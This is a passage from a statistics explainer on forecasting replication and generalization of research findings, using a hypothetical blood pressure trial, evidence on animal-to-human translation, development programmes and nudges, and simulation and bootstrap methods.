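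The preprint's argument also applies only to verdicts of success or failure. A meta-analysis can extract information about heterogeneity from estimates with standard errors. Buzbas and Devezer use estimates themselves for Many Labs 4, and they agree that repeats are useful for measuring effects and how much those effects vary.

Their argument does give replicators a good reason to spread their effort across several sites. With h = 0.8, a blood pressure trial of 1,000 patients in one hospital would estimate the common mean with a standard error of √(0.1 + 0.64) = 0.86 mmHg. Ten trials of 100 patients, each in a different hospital, would reduce it to √(1.64 / 10) = 0.40 mmHg.

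### Errors that both studies share

Some errors have the opposite effect to heterogeneity and make studies agree. Suppose the blood pressure treatment does nothing, and every patient takes the placebo first and the treatment second. Patients grow calmer as they get used to having their blood pressure taken, so their readings fall by 2 mmHg between the two periods. The original team mistakes this fall for an effect of the treatment.

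A second team that copies the procedure will make the same mistake. With 100 patients it has a 52% chance of finding a significant reduction, and with 400 patients it has a 98% chance. Repeating the trial in ten hospitals would average out random differences between them, but the 2 mmHg error would remain in every trial. Buzbas and Devezer quote the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, who calls this the "replication paradox", in which "the more we replicate, the surer we fool ourselves".

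They also calculate how a shared error can raise or lower a replication rate. In their example, laboratories give participants a stimulus whose strength varies slightly and randomly between laboratories. If all the laboratories make the stimulus too strong by the same amount, the average success rate can rise from 83% to 97%. If they all make it too weak by that amount, the rate falls to 50%.

A larger h is the wrong correction for an error shared by the original and the repeat. Such an error makes the two results more likely to agree, but a larger h lowers the forecast. A forecast of 90% for the flawed blood pressure trial could be accurate about the repeat and still mislead anyone who took it as the chance that the treatment works. The forecaster needs a separate estimate of the shared error, which physicists call a systematic error.

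The second team can expose the error by changing the suspect part of the procedure, in this case by giving half the patients the treatment first. The more likely it seems that the order of treatment explains the original result, the lower the forecast for this new trial should be. But if the new trial succeeds, it will rule out that explanation, which exact copies of the original trial could not do because they would all use the same order.

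## Predicting whether a finding carries over to a new setting

True effects mostly varied little between the Many Labs sites. But an h estimated from close repeats like these is usually too small for translation, where people choose the new setting because it differs from the original. A larger h would still not account for a shift in the average effect, because it widens the range of true effects equally in both directions.

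Alongi and colleagues use the amount of heterogeneity to judge how far a study has moved from a close replication towards what they call an extension. Researchers often can't tell in advance where a study falls. For example, drugs that inhibit the same molecule might be interchangeable in patients, or small differences between them might matter.

### What can change

The checklist of units, treatments, observations and setting comes from the psychologist Lee Cronbach. The table applies it to the blood pressure finding and to medical research, with examples from *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024).

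| What changes | Blood pressure treatment | Medical research |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Patients with kidney disease | Stroke experiments use young, healthy animals, but most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses |
| Treatment | Half the dose | Animals get drugs about 9.5 minutes after cardiac arrest, people after about 19.4 |
| Observations | Strokes over five years | Animal studies tend to measure mechanisms, human trials whether patients improve |
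| Setting | A clinic with few follow-up visits | Trials are more tightly controlled than ordinary care |

For each row, the forecaster can ask whether the change is likely to weaken, strengthen or remove the effect. The method for turning the answers into a probability depends on how much evidence there is from other settings.

### With results from several settings

Suppose five countries have each run the blood pressure trial with 400 patients, so each estimate has a standard error of 0.5 mmHg. The estimated reductions are 3.5, 2.5, 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 mmHg. Their average is 2.0 and their variance is 1.25. Sampling error explains 0.5² = 0.25 of that variance, which leaves h² = 1.00. The true effect therefore varies between countries with a standard deviation of about 1 mmHg.

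The average of the five estimates has a variance of 1.25 / 5 = 0.25. Adding h² gives the variance for the true effect in a sixth country, and adding another 0.25 for sampling error gives the variance for the estimate from a 400-patient trial there. Five countries provide only a rough estimate of the spread, so the 95% intervals extend 2.78 standard deviations each way instead of 1.96. (The multiplier comes from Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom.)

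| Quantity | Standard deviation | 95% interval (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect across countries | 0.50 | 0.6 to 3.4 |
| True effect in a sixth country | 1.12 | −1.1 to 5.1 |
| Estimate from a new trial in a sixth country | 1.22 | −1.4 to 5.4 |

Articles that pool several trials often report only an interval for the average effect, which is much too narrow to forecast the effect in the next country. The new trial has a 91% chance of finding a reduction and a 77% chance of finding a significant one. Data from more countries would improve the forecast, but only to a limited extent. Even with 20 countries showing the same spread, the interval for the true effect in the next one would run from −0.2 to 4.2 mmHg.

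These intervals assume that nothing known in advance sets the sixth country apart from the other five, which holds if it was drawn at random from the same list. If a health ministry chose the country because its patients are much older, the forecaster should treat the interval's width as a minimum.

### When the people differ in known ways

If the new population has a different mix of people, the forecaster can reweight the original result:

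effect in the new setting = sum of (share of each subgroup in the new setting × effect in that subgroup).

Suppose the original trial had 80 patients under 65, whose blood pressure fell by 3.0 mmHg, and 20 older patients, whose blood pressure fell by 0.5 mmHg. The overall reduction is 0.8 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.5 mmHg. At a clinic where 70% of patients are 65 or over, the expected reduction is 0.3 × 3.0 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.25 mmHg.

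Reweighting a trial's results to match the ages of a clinic's patients works only if the treatment has the same effect within each age group in both places. This assumption fails if the clinic's older patients are frailer than the trial's and frailty makes the treatment less effective. The trial must also have included every age group the clinic treats. If nobody over 80 took part, reweighting can't estimate the effect for them.

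Reweighting also raises the standard error from 1 to 1.6 mmHg, because the estimate now relies heavily on 20 older patients. The 2.5 mmHg gap between the age groups is doubtful too, since its standard error is also 2.5 mmHg and chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. It is therefore sensible to pull the subgroup estimates towards each other before reweighting. Halving the gap gives an expected reduction of 1.9 mmHg at the clinic, compared with 2.5 mmHg in the original estimate and 1.25 mmHg from reweighting alone.

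### With one study only

Forecasters often have only one study, with no useful breakdown by subgroup. They then have to estimate how much of the effect is likely to carry over to the new setting, and the chance that none of it will.

With h = 0.8 and the shrinkage prior, the chance of a significant result from another 100 patients was 36%, or 0.357 before rounding. Suppose there is also a 0.1 chance that the treatment does nothing in the new setting. A useless treatment still produces a significant reduction 2.5% of the time, so the forecast is

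0.9 × 0.357 + 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.32.

The 0.1 should cover only failures caused by the change of setting. The shrinkage prior already accounts for the possibility that the treatment did little in the original hospital, and counting that possibility twice would make the forecast too low.

The next table adds a change in size, by multiplying the true effect by the share that carries over.

| Share of the effect that carries over | No chance of total failure | 0.1 chance | 0.5 chance |
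|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36% | 32% | 19% |
| Three quarters | 25% | 23% | 14% |
| Half | 14% | 13% | 8% |

A forecaster who keeps the 0.1 and finds the three shares equally likely can average the middle column, which gives 23%. (Simulation can handle a continuous range of shares.)

A 10% chance of total failure makes little difference to the forecast for a small trial, which would probably miss significance anyway. It lowers the forecast more for a large trial, from 87% to 78% with unlimited patients and the full effect.

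### From animals to people

Past translations are the obvious place to look for these probabilities, but the published rates count quite different things as success.

Ineichen and colleagues collected 122 systematic reviews covering 367 therapies for 54 diseases. Of the 281 therapies first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, half had reached a human study of some kind, 40% had reached a randomized trial and 5% had been approved.

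An approval rate differs from a replication rate because a therapy can work in people and still miss approval if it has serious side effects or nobody pays for a large trial. The 5% is also a share of therapies that researchers had tested in animals, whatever the result. *The 5% Problem* (2026), an article on how other researchers have used the figure, describes it as the share of interventions "that succeed in animal studies", which is a different group. For 49 of the therapies, the first animal experiment came after the first human study, so the animal results could not have predicted that study's result.

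Ineichen and colleagues also report 86% "concordance" between animal and human results, which is easy to misread. It comes from 62 therapies with at least five animal studies each. Of the animal studies, 79% were positive, compared with 62% of all clinical studies and 50% of randomized trials. For each therapy, the analysis divides one positive rate by the other and then averages the ratios. (The paper's methods section puts the animal rate on top, but a ratio below 1 fits these counts only if the human rate is on top.)

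The average ratio can be near 1 even when animal results don't predict human ones. For example, if one therapy has positive results in 80% of animal studies and 40% of human studies, and another has 40% and 80%, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their average on a logarithmic scale, the usual way to average ratios, is exactly 1, although the therapy that did better in animals did worse in people. The classification also relied on the authors' own conclusions, and some authors describe weak results generously.

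Diseases with higher concordance don't always have higher approval rates. Therapies for circulatory diseases had a concordance ratio of 0.88 and a 1% approval rate, while cancer therapies had a ratio of 0.66 and a 20% approval rate. The cancer ratio is based on three therapies, so the contrast may be partly due to chance.

A forecaster wants to know how often therapies that work in animals also work in people, but few studies have counted this, and their samples are small. *Animal to human translation*, a 2019 review, describes one project that followed 101 articles reporting promising interventions based on animal data. Researchers had tested 16 of the interventions in clinical trials, and 12 had positive results, which is 75% of those tested but 12% of all the promising ones. Developers presumably chose the 16 because they seemed most likely to work, so the rate for an average promising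 result probably lies between the two figures. The review also cites a comparison of six interventions in which animal and human results agreed for three.

A newer review, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026), covers 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents. About 20% of the studies led to human trials for the same or a related condition. The review could classify the fate of 83 drugs:

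| Outcome | Drugs |
|---|---|
| New drug approved for the tested use | 3 |
| Approved for that use, with caveats | 4 |
| Approved for a different use | 29 |
| Approved in some regions only | 5 |
| Not approved | 27 |
| Failed | 15 |

The success rate is 4%, 8% or 49%, depending on which rows are counted. Some drugs, such as statins, were approved for a different use, and that approval doesn't show whether they help people with acute injuries.

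Effects also tend to be smaller in people than in animals. Ineichen and colleagues describe a review of 37 stroke treatments whose benefits were smaller in early clinical trials than in animal studies, and smaller still in large trials. With one cancer-killing virus, 80% to 100% of tumours regressed in animals, compared with 0% to 24% in people. Poor methods explain part of this, since many of the animal studies lacked randomization or blinding. For a drug with only animal evidence, a 0.1 chance of total failure therefore looks far too low, and a figure closer to 0.5 is easier to defend.

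### From one development programme to another

In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) analysed 635 evaluations, 474 of them randomized trials. They covered 20 types of programme in poorer countries, including deworming, microfinance and cash payments to families who send their children to school. For each combination of programme and outcome, Vivalt estimated the average effect and how much the true effect varied between studies, then used both estimates to calculate how well earlier studies would predict another one.

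In *Generalisability*, Collins reports that the typical chance of correctly predicting whether the effect in a similar study would be positive or negative was 61%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A simple prediction of the effect's size was likely to be wrong by about 249%. With an error that large, a forecast that a programme would raise school enrolment by 4 percentage points could easily be off by 10 points.

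The figure varies widely between programmes. In slides from June 2019, when the overall figure was 67%, Vivalt reported a chance of at least 90% for only a few combinations of programme and outcome: bed nets and malaria, conditional cash payments and school enrolment, and text-message reminders and attendance. For most outcomes of microfinance and financial literacy training, the chance was barely above 50%.

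Sampling error accounted for only 9% of the variation between results, so larger trials would have done little to make the next result easier to predict. In close repeats of psychology studies, by contrast, sampling error explained most of the variation. But two programmes called "microfinance" may differ in loan size, interest rate and clients, so their results may vary because of the treatment as well as the place.

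Knowing more about each programme helps somewhat. Government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even among studies of similar size. In the slides, Vivalt looked for the single characteristic that best explained the remaining variation. Across 36 studies of the effect of cash payments on enrolment, accounting for that characteristic reduced the variance between studies from 0.0010 to 0.0008. For the effect of deworming on children's weight for height, it reduced the variance by almost three quarters, but with only five studies, the best of several candidate characteristics will often fit well by chance.

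Location made surprisingly little difference to how well results generalized. In a comment on a forum post about these findings, Vivalt wrote that a result from Kenya did not generalize very well even to Kenya. A government that insists on a trial in its own country may gain less than it expects.

### From a trial to large-scale use

A nudge changes how people encounter a choice without forbidding any option or significantly changing financial incentives. A typical example is a letter reminding people to get vaccinated. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials run by two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges with government agencies. Those 126 trials covered 23 million people and included unpublished results.

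Nudges in the journals raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by an average of 8.7 percentage points, while those from the nudge units raised it by 1.4.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication combined with small samples. The typical group receiving a nudge had 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the nudge units' trials, so the journal trials could detect only large effects. Removing 70% of the 7.3-point gap lowers the journal average to about 3.6 points. On that figure, roughly 40% of the effect survived the move to government, compared with one sixth on the uncorrected average. The corrected average is very uncertain. In a 2020 version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos estimated it at 3.2 points with a standard error of 1.9.

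Most of the remaining gap came from differences in the nudges. Academics more often used in-person contact, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails. No pair of trials tested the same nudge at both scales, so we can't tell from the data how much a nudge's effect shrinks when a government adopts it unchanged.

For the blood pressure trial, this means correcting for inflation before predicting the effect in the new setting. The shrinkage prior has already reduced the estimate from 2.5 mmHg to 1.37, so cutting it by a further five sixths because "things shrink at scale" would correct for the winner's curse twice. The experts whom DellaVigna and Linos surveyed seem to have made the opposite mistake. Their median forecast for the nudge units was 4 points, perhaps because they knew the published results best, while the median forecast from people who worked with nudges in practice was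 1.95.

### Four questions from one model

Alongi and colleagues propose a single model for studies of related populations. Like the heterogeneity model, it has a common effect and a separate true effect for each study. It treats the heterogeneity as unknown, though, where Pawel and Held chose one value for it. The model answers four questions:

1. Do the true effects in the different studies agree with one another?
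2. Do they agree with the common effect?
3. Does the effect predicted from the other studies agree with the effect in a study left out of the analysis?
4. Is the common effect large enough to matter?

Two effects agree if both exceed the smallest effect that matters, in the same direction, or if both are too small to matter. Each answer is a probability.

Alongi and colleagues tested the model on a genetic variant that affects the activity of KLF14, a gene linked to type 2 diabetes. Researchers had studied this effect almost entirely in people of European ancestry. The data covered fat tissue from 628 donors: 531 European Americans, 78 African Americans and a third group of 19 Asian American or Hispanic donors. Alongi and colleagues treated each group as a study and used 227 comparable pairs of variants and genes for the prior.

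They found no outside standard for how large an effect must be to matter, so they set the threshold at 10% of the gene's baseline activity, measured on the scale of the analysis. The threshold was 0.86 units, equivalent to a 21% change in activity for each copy of the variant.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The common effect is large enough to matter | 0.27 |
| All three groups agree | 0.43 |
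| At least one other group agrees, if the European American effect matters | 0.50 |
| At least two groups have negligible effects, if the common effect is negligible | 0.84 |
| Predicted and observed African American effects agree | 0.36 |
| Both of these effects matter and have the same direction | 0.027 |
| The effect in a new group is large enough to matter | 0.38 |

The 0.36 for the left-out African American group is better than it looks, because even a perfect match would have scored only about 0.52. The prediction came from two groups, one with 19 people, so it was bound to be vague. Alongi and colleagues see this test mainly as a check on whether the groups belong in the same model.

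The 0.38 for a new group is the probability of a large effect in either direction, so it is not the chance that a new group would confirm the European American result. It is higher than the 0.27 for the common effect because a new group may differ from the average.

Some of the agreement comes from the model. The estimated effect for the African American donors was −0.29 when they were analysed almost entirely on their own. The joint model pulled this up to 0.50, towards the estimate for the much larger European American group. The chance that another group agrees with the European American effect was also 0.50, but changing the prior for heterogeneity moved it to between 0.41 and 0.79. With three groups of very unequal size, the data are not enough to determine how much the effect varies by ancestry.

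The variant is a marker that people tend to inherit together with another variant that changes the gene's activity. The link between the two may be weaker in some populations, so the measured effect could differ between groups even if the gene works the same way in all of them.

When the forecast for a new group is low, Alongi and colleagues advise finding out why before planning another study. Another study will make the forecast more precise if the cause is too few studies, but it won't make the finding carry over if the effect really varies.

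### Settings unlike any seen before

Every method so far assumes that a probability distribution can describe how the new setting resembles the old ones. The objection is that this assumption fails for a truly new kind of setting. Ineichen and colleagues give the example of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug that worked in both animals and people. In people it also had a severe side effect, caused by a virus not present in rodents. A thousand rodent studies would have produced a very narrow but wrong prediction interval for the drug's harms.

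*Sign Congruence, External Validity, and Replication* shows that researchers can compare two studies' results to learn whether a finding holds elsewhere only if the studies have essentially the same design. If a second team changes both the population and the way it measures the outcome, either change could explain a different result.

A common argument is that people can predict whether a finding will carry over by reasoning about why the treatment works. Bates and Glennerster (2017) argue in *The Generalizability Puzzle* that we can use rigorous evaluations to learn about places beyond those studied. Bed nets, for example, prevent malaria by keeping mosquitoes away, so we can predict without a statistical model that they will do little where there is no malaria. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to 123 nudge trials and to large trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination,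 examining how a nudge's effect depends on how motivated people already were and what they would otherwise have done.

In the same forum comment, Vivalt agreed that interventions with a clear theory behind them should be easier to predict, but suspected, without convincing evidence, that small details of how staff carry out a programme may often matter more than the mechanism. This suspicion fits the weak influence of location, since a mechanism that depends on local conditions should make results from the same country more alike.

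Knowing the mechanism behind a finding seems most useful for spotting total failures. Suppose the blood pressure treatment works by making the kidneys remove more salt, and a doctor wants to give it to patients whose kidneys no longer function. The chance that nothing carries over might then be 0.9 instead of 0.1, a change that nothing in the original trial's data would have suggested. The forecast would fall from 32% to 0.1 × 0.357 + 0.9 × 0.025, or about 6%.

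Knowing the mechanism is less helpful for predicting the size of an effect that does carry over. If neither mechanism nor past experience narrows the chance of total failure, giving a range is more honest than giving a single number. For the blood pressure treatment, a chance of total failure between 0.1 and 0.5 puts the forecast between 19% and 32%, even if the effect keeps its full size whenever it carries over.

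## Combining the uncertainties by simulation

A short formula was enough to produce the 32% forecast for the blood pressure treatment because nearly every uncertainty in it followed a bell curve. That isn't true of many studies. A forecaster can still predict whether they will replicate by simulating the planned replication thousands of times on a computer, each time under different plausible conditions, and counting how often it succeeds.

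### When the formulas stop working

The formulas assume that estimates follow a bell curve and that the forecaster knows their standard errors. These assumptions nearly hold for a trial with 100 patients, but in a small sample the standard error is itself a rough estimate. Counts take only whole-number values, while a bell curve is continuous. With skewed data, such as hospital costs, a few extreme patients raise both the average and the standard deviation, so the test statistic no longer follows its textbook distribution. And if success requires several tests to give particular results, a single bell curve can't describe them all.

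Uncertainty about the heterogeneity h also complicates the forecast. Alongi and colleagues point out that the predictive distribution loses its closed form once h has its own probability distribution. If h has only a few candidate values, a weighted average of the forecasts is enough. Suppose h for the blood pressure treatment is equally likely to be 0, 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 mmHg. The four forecasts for another 100 patients run from 41% down to 33%, and their average, weighted by how well each value of h fits the original result, is 37%. Simulation is easier when h and other inputs can each take any value in a range.

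### A trial with ten patients

Suppose the original trial had only 10 patients but still found a reduction of 2.5 mmHg with a standard error of 1 mmHg. The patients' responses would then have a standard deviation of 3.16 mmHg instead of 10. The team has to estimate that standard deviation from 10 people, so it compares the ratio of the reduction to its standard error, 2.5, with Student's t distribution instead of the bell curve. The shape of the t distribution depends on the degrees of freedom, here 10 − 1 = 9, and its heavier tails raise the p-value from 0.012 to 0.034.

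The usual flat reference prior for this case gives equal weight to every effect size and to every value of the logarithm of the standard deviation. The predictive distribution is still centred on 2.5 mmHg, but it now has the t distribution's heavier tails. If T₉(x) is the share of that distribution below x,

same-sign probability = T₉(2.5 / √2) = 0.94,

compared with 0.96 before.

The chance of a significant repeat also depends on the standard deviation that the new team happens to measure. If the true value is 3.16 mmHg, a new sample of 10 will show a value between about 1.7 and 4.6 mmHg 95% of the time. To be significant, the new estimate has to reach 2.26 of the new study's own standard errors, which could mean a reduction of 1.2 mmHg in one sample and 3.3 mmHg in another. The forecast has to average over this:

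significant-replication probability = average of Φ((2.5 × A − 2.26 × B) / √2).

A is the original study's measured standard deviation divided by the true one, and B is the same ratio for the new study. Each is distributed as the square root of X/9, where X is a chi-square variable with 9 degrees of freedom. The average is 0.56.

| Same estimate and standard error | 100 patients | 10 patients |
|---|---|---|
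| Two-sided p-value | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| True effect is positive | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Same sign again | 96% | 94% |
| Significant again | 65% | 56% |

The first column treats the standard deviation as known. Dropping that assumption would lower its 65% only to 64%.

Most of the fall to 56% comes from the stricter threshold, 2.26 standard errors instead of 1.96. The random standard deviations matter more when the original result is strong. If the ten-patient trial had found a ratio of 6 instead of 2.5, the repeat would have almost a 4% chance of missing significance. A forecaster who used the stricter threshold but treated the standard deviation as known would put that chance at 0.4%.

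Costello and Watts (2020), in *Distributional Null Hypothesis Testing with the T distribution*, derive a small-sample formula that replaces the bell curve with a t distribution. As a shortcut, it uses one sample standard deviation for both studies. With a flat prior, this barely changes the forecast for a ratio of 2.5, but for a ratio of 6 it puts the chance of missing significance at 1.3%, about a third of the correct value.

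### Counts

A paper might report only that blood pressure fell in 15 of 20 patients. If the treatment did nothing, each patient's blood pressure would be equally likely to rise or fall, and the probability of a split at least this uneven (the two-sided p-value) would be 0.041. With 14 falls the p-value would be 0.115, so a repeat with 20 patients needs at least 15 falls to be significant.

Costello and Watts (2020), in *Significance and Replication in simple counting experiments*, start from a prior under which every possible count is equally likely. This amounts to a flat prior on the share of patients whose blood pressure falls. After 15 falls and 5 rises, the posterior for that share is a beta distribution with parameters 16 and 6, which has an average of 73%. The chance of exactly K falls among the next 20 patients is

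C(20, K) × B(K + 16, 26 − K) / B(16, 6),

where C(20, K) is the number of ways to choose K patients out of 20 and B is the beta function. Adding up the results for K from 15 to 20 gives a 54% chance of a significant repeat.

Another common choice, a prior that is flat on the logarithm of the odds, leaves the expected share at 75% and gives a forecast of 61%. Both priors look uninformative, but with only 20 patients, the choice between them moves the forecast by seven percentage points. The bell-curve formula, with z = 2.24, gives 58%.

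Simple counts still have an exact formula. It stops being enough once the share also varies between hospitals, or once some patients drop out.

### The simulation, step by step

Simulation works the same way in all these cases. This version uses the blood pressure trial, where each patient's response is the difference between the treatment and placebo periods.

1. **Draw a common effect and a standard deviation from the posterior.** For the 100-patient trial with the shrinkage prior, the common effect comes from a bell curve with mean 1.37 mmHg and standard deviation 0.95 mmHg, and the patients' standard deviation is close to 10 mmHg.
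2. **Draw the new setting's departure from the common effect.** It comes from a bell curve around zero with standard deviation h, here 0.8 mmHg, a value that reflects how widely true effects could believably differ. The original hospital's departure needs no draw, because the posterior already allows for it.
3. **Draw whether the effect carries over.** With probability 0.1, a figure that should come from past translations and from knowledge of the mechanism, set the true effect to zero.
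4. **Generate a new data set of the planned size.** Draw 100 patients' responses around the true effect. If real responses are skewed or some patients are likely to drop out, the generated ones should be too.
5. **Run the planned test.** This should be the exact analysis in the new study's protocol, including any interim look at the data.
6. **Record whether the result meets the criterion for success.**
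7. **Repeat, say 10,000 times.** The share of successes is the forecast.

In pseudocode:

```
successes = 0
repeat 10,000 times:
    sigma, common = draw from the posterior
    effect = common + normal(mean 0, sd h)
    if random(0 to 1) < 0.1:
        effect = 0
    data = 100 draws from normal(mean effect, sd sigma)
    if mean(data) > 0 and p_value(data) <= 0.05:
        successes = successes + 1
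forecast = successes / 10,000
```

In step 1 for the ten-patient trial with the reference prior, the program draws a chi-square variable X with 9 degrees of freedom and sets sigma to 3.16 × √(9 / X). It then draws the effect from a bell curve centred on 2.5 with standard deviation sigma / √10. The posterior for a more complicated model usually has no such short recipe, so forecasters use general-purpose software to draw from it.

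Alongi and colleagues use the first two steps in their model. For each posterior draw of the common effect and the heterogeneity, they draw a new deviation and add it to the common effect, which gives the true effect in a future study. They stop there because they want the probability that the true effect is large enough to matter. Steps 4 to 6 use the same draws to forecast the result of a trial of a given size.

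Changing the question usually takes one line of code. If the share of the effect that carries over could be anything between 50% and 100%, the program multiplies the effect by a random number in that range, and the forecast falls from 32% to 23%. If success also requires a reduction of at least 2 mmHg, we add a second condition to step 6.

### Checking the program

A forecaster should first run the program on a case with a known answer, which here is the formula's 32% (0.323 to three decimal places). The formula treats the patients' standard deviation as known, so the check should keep sigma at 10 and use the 1.96 threshold. About 95% of runs with 10,000 repetitions will then give a result between 0.314 and 0.333. Using a t-test instead lowers the correct answer to about 0.320, a change too small to detect in one run of this length.

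Switching off parts of the program helps to locate a mistake. Setting both h and the chance of total failure to zero, and recalculating the posterior to match, should give a forecast of 41%. Also using a flat prior should raise the forecast to 65%. If the true effect is always zero, the share of successes should be 2.5%.

Some mistakes produce plausible numbers, so they are easy to miss. Here is what each would do to the 32%:

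| Mistake | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Fixing the effect at the original estimate, 2.5 mmHg | 64% |
| Fixing the effect at the shrunken estimate, 1.37 mmHg | 25% |
| Counting the new study's sampling error twice | 34% |
| Using one draw of the effect for all 10,000 repeats | Anything from under 1% to about 96% |

Fixing the effect at 1.37 mmHg makes the forecast too low. That value is below the significance threshold, so a repeat with 100 patients would succeed mainly if the true effect were larger, and fixing the effect excludes that possibility.

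The program counts the new study's sampling error twice if it draws that study's estimate from the predictive distribution, which already includes the error, and then generates patients around that estimate. It should generate patients around a draw of the *true* effect instead.

The hardest mistake to notice is using one draw of the effect throughout, which happens when the line that draws it sits above the loop instead of inside it. The program then calculates the power of the repeat very precisely, but for only one randomly chosen effect, so the output looks stable. Only running the whole program again with a different random seed would reveal the problem.

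When several teams will repeat the same finding, they should share one draw of the common effect in each run of the loop, because they are testing the same treatment. Each team still needs its own departure from that effect and its own draw for carrying over. For two new hospitals with 100 patients each, the chance that both trials succeed is then about 15%, rather than the 10% from multiplying their individual chances of 32%.

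### How wrong the answer can be

Three different errors can affect a simulated forecast, and running the program for longer reduces only one of them.

**Simulation error** comes from using a finite number of draws. For N independent draws and a true probability p, its typical size is √(p(1 − p) / N), which is about 0.005 for a forecast of 0.32 and 10,000 draws. Using four times as many draws would halve the error.

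The formula understates the simulation error if the draws are correlated. They are correlated in Markov chain Monte Carlo, the usual method for complicated posteriors, because it makes each draw by adjusting the previous one. N should then be the effective sample size, which is the number of independent draws that would be equally informative. If successive outcomes have a correlation of 0.9 that decays geometrically with distance, 10,000 draws are equivalent to only about 526 independent ones, and the simulation error is 0.02. The relevant correlation is between the runs' outcomes (success or failure), and it is usually weaker than the correlation between effect sizes because every run adds new patients.

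If an event never occurs in the simulation, its estimated probability and the estimated error are both zero, which is wrong. The probability that an event with probability p never occurs in N independent draws is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/N. Under the flat prior, for example, an exact repeat of the blood pressure trial has a 0.08% chance of being significant in the wrong direction. A simulation with 1,000 draws would contain no such result nearly half the time, and the forecaster should then report "below 0.3%" instead of zero.

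**Approximation error** arises when the program draws from a distribution that only approximates the posterior. Suppose the forecaster for the ten-patient trial fixes the standard deviation at 3.16 mmHg and draws the effect from a bell curve, but otherwise runs the right t-test. The forecast will settle at 58% instead of the 56% implied by the reference prior, and more draws would only make the 58% more precise. To find such errors, the forecaster can test the program on a case with a known exact answer, or compare its result with that of a slower, more accurate method.

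Model error remains even if the program does what the forecaster intended. The prior may come from the wrong group of studies, or the treatment may vary between hospitals in a way that a bell curve doesn't describe. The best available check is to change the assumptions and see how much the forecast changes.

| One change to the model | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| h = 0.4 mmHg | 36% |
| h = 1.2 mmHg | 30% |
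| 0.5 chance of total failure | 19% |
| Half the effect carries over when any does | 13% |
| Flat prior on the common effect | 56% |

The simulation error of 0.005 is much smaller than these differences. A forecaster who has reason to reject the flat prior but finds every other row defensible should report something like "about 32%, and between 13% and 36% under other reasonable assumptions". A forecast of 32.3% would suggest more precision than the inputs have.

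Heavier tails are also worth trying. Alongi and colleagues let true effects vary between studies according to a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which allows for an occasional study far from the rest. With a scale of 0.8 mmHg, about 6% of hospitals would differ from the common mean by more than 2.4 mmHg, compared with 0.3% under a bell curve. If the common mean were exactly 1.37 mmHg, the treatment would raise blood pressure in 9% of hospitals instead of 4%. Heavier tails make the most difference to forecasts for very large repeats, because these have little sampling error to obscure the effect of the tails.

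### Forecasts from the original data alone

Several groups of statisticians have tried to predict the result of a repeat study without using a prior from other studies. Much of this work concerns drug approval. The US Food and Drug Administration normally requires at least two adequate trials of a new drug, but a 1997 law lets it accept one in some cases. Shao and Chow (2002), in *Reproducibility probability in clinical trials*, proposed calculating the chance that a second trial would confirm the first, to help regulators decide whether one trial is enough and companies choose the size of the next.

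Of the three methods studied, the estimated power approach is the conditional power calculation, which gives 71% for the blood pressure trial. The Bayesian approach with a flat prior is the predictive calculation, which gives 65%. The confidence bound approach calculates power at an effect near the bottom of the plausible range. A 95% lower bound on the true effect is 2.5 − 1.645 = 0.86 mmHg, and the power at that effect is 13%.

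The confidence bound is sensible for a regulator who wants strong protection against skipping a needed trial. It reaches 80% when the original z-value is about 4.45, a p-value of roughly 0.000009. Because the bound is deliberately pessimistic, 13% is far too low as a forecast.

De Capitani and De Martini showed in *Improving Reproducibility Probability estimation, preserving RP-testing* that these methods are linked. For a z-test, calculating the lower bound at every confidence level from 0% to 100% and averaging the resulting powers gives exactly the flat-prior forecast. This average is also more stable than the estimated power. When the true chance of success is 50%, the estimated power is typically off by 29 percentage points, and the average by about 23. Both errors are large, as one would expect from a single study.

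Both forecasts are above 50% exactly when the original z-test is significant. De Capitani and De Martini treat this as an advantage, because a researcher could test a hypothesis by checking whether the estimated probability exceeds 50%. But for a fixed significance level and a replication with the same sample size, both forecasts, like p-rep, are only the p-value on another scale.

All these methods still need a formula for the test's power. For rank tests, which use only the order of the measurements, researchers can estimate the power from the data. *Reproducibility probability estimation and testing for the Wilcoxon rank-sum test* (De Capitani and De Martini, 2015) compares several ways of doing this and finds that the best and worst differ by only 5% to 10%.

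#### Resampling the patients

The bootstrap avoids formulas. The program draws 100 patients at random from the original 100, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, and uses the result as a new trial. As *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) explains, this treats the observed data as if they were the whole population. The method works well for averages, but for some other statistics the results stay wrong no matter how large the sample is.

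Even for averages, the share of resampled trials that are significant is the estimated power again, not a proper replication forecast. The resampled estimates are centred on 2.5 mmHg with a standard deviation of about 1 mmHg, so roughly 71% of them are significant. Resampling treats the original patients as the population, which fixes the true effect at 2.5 mmHg, just as plugging the estimate into a power formula does.

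The forecaster can fix this by first resampling the original patients to create a plausible population, then drawing the new trial from that population. Together, the two sources of variation give a standard deviation of about 1.41 mmHg, and the share of significant results falls to about 65%. The Bayesian bootstrap does much the same by giving each original patient a random weight in every run. Huson (2009), in *The Bayesian Bootstrap in a Predictive Power Analysis*, applied it to data from earlier clinical trials because trying a few alternative inputs does not fully show how uncertain a power calculation is.

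Predictive bootstraps include the extra variation in a single pass. Aldawsari, Coolen-Maturi and Coolen (2025), in *Parametric Predictive Bootstrap Method for the Reproducibility of Hypothesis Tests*, fit a distribution to the data and draw one new patient from it. They add that patient to the data, refit the distribution, and repeat until the new trial is complete. They then run the test on the new patients only. An unusually high first draw pulls later draws upward, which imitates uncertainty about the true average. For a bell curve, the new trial's average varies by very nearly the same √(s₁² + s₂²) as in the flat-prior formula.

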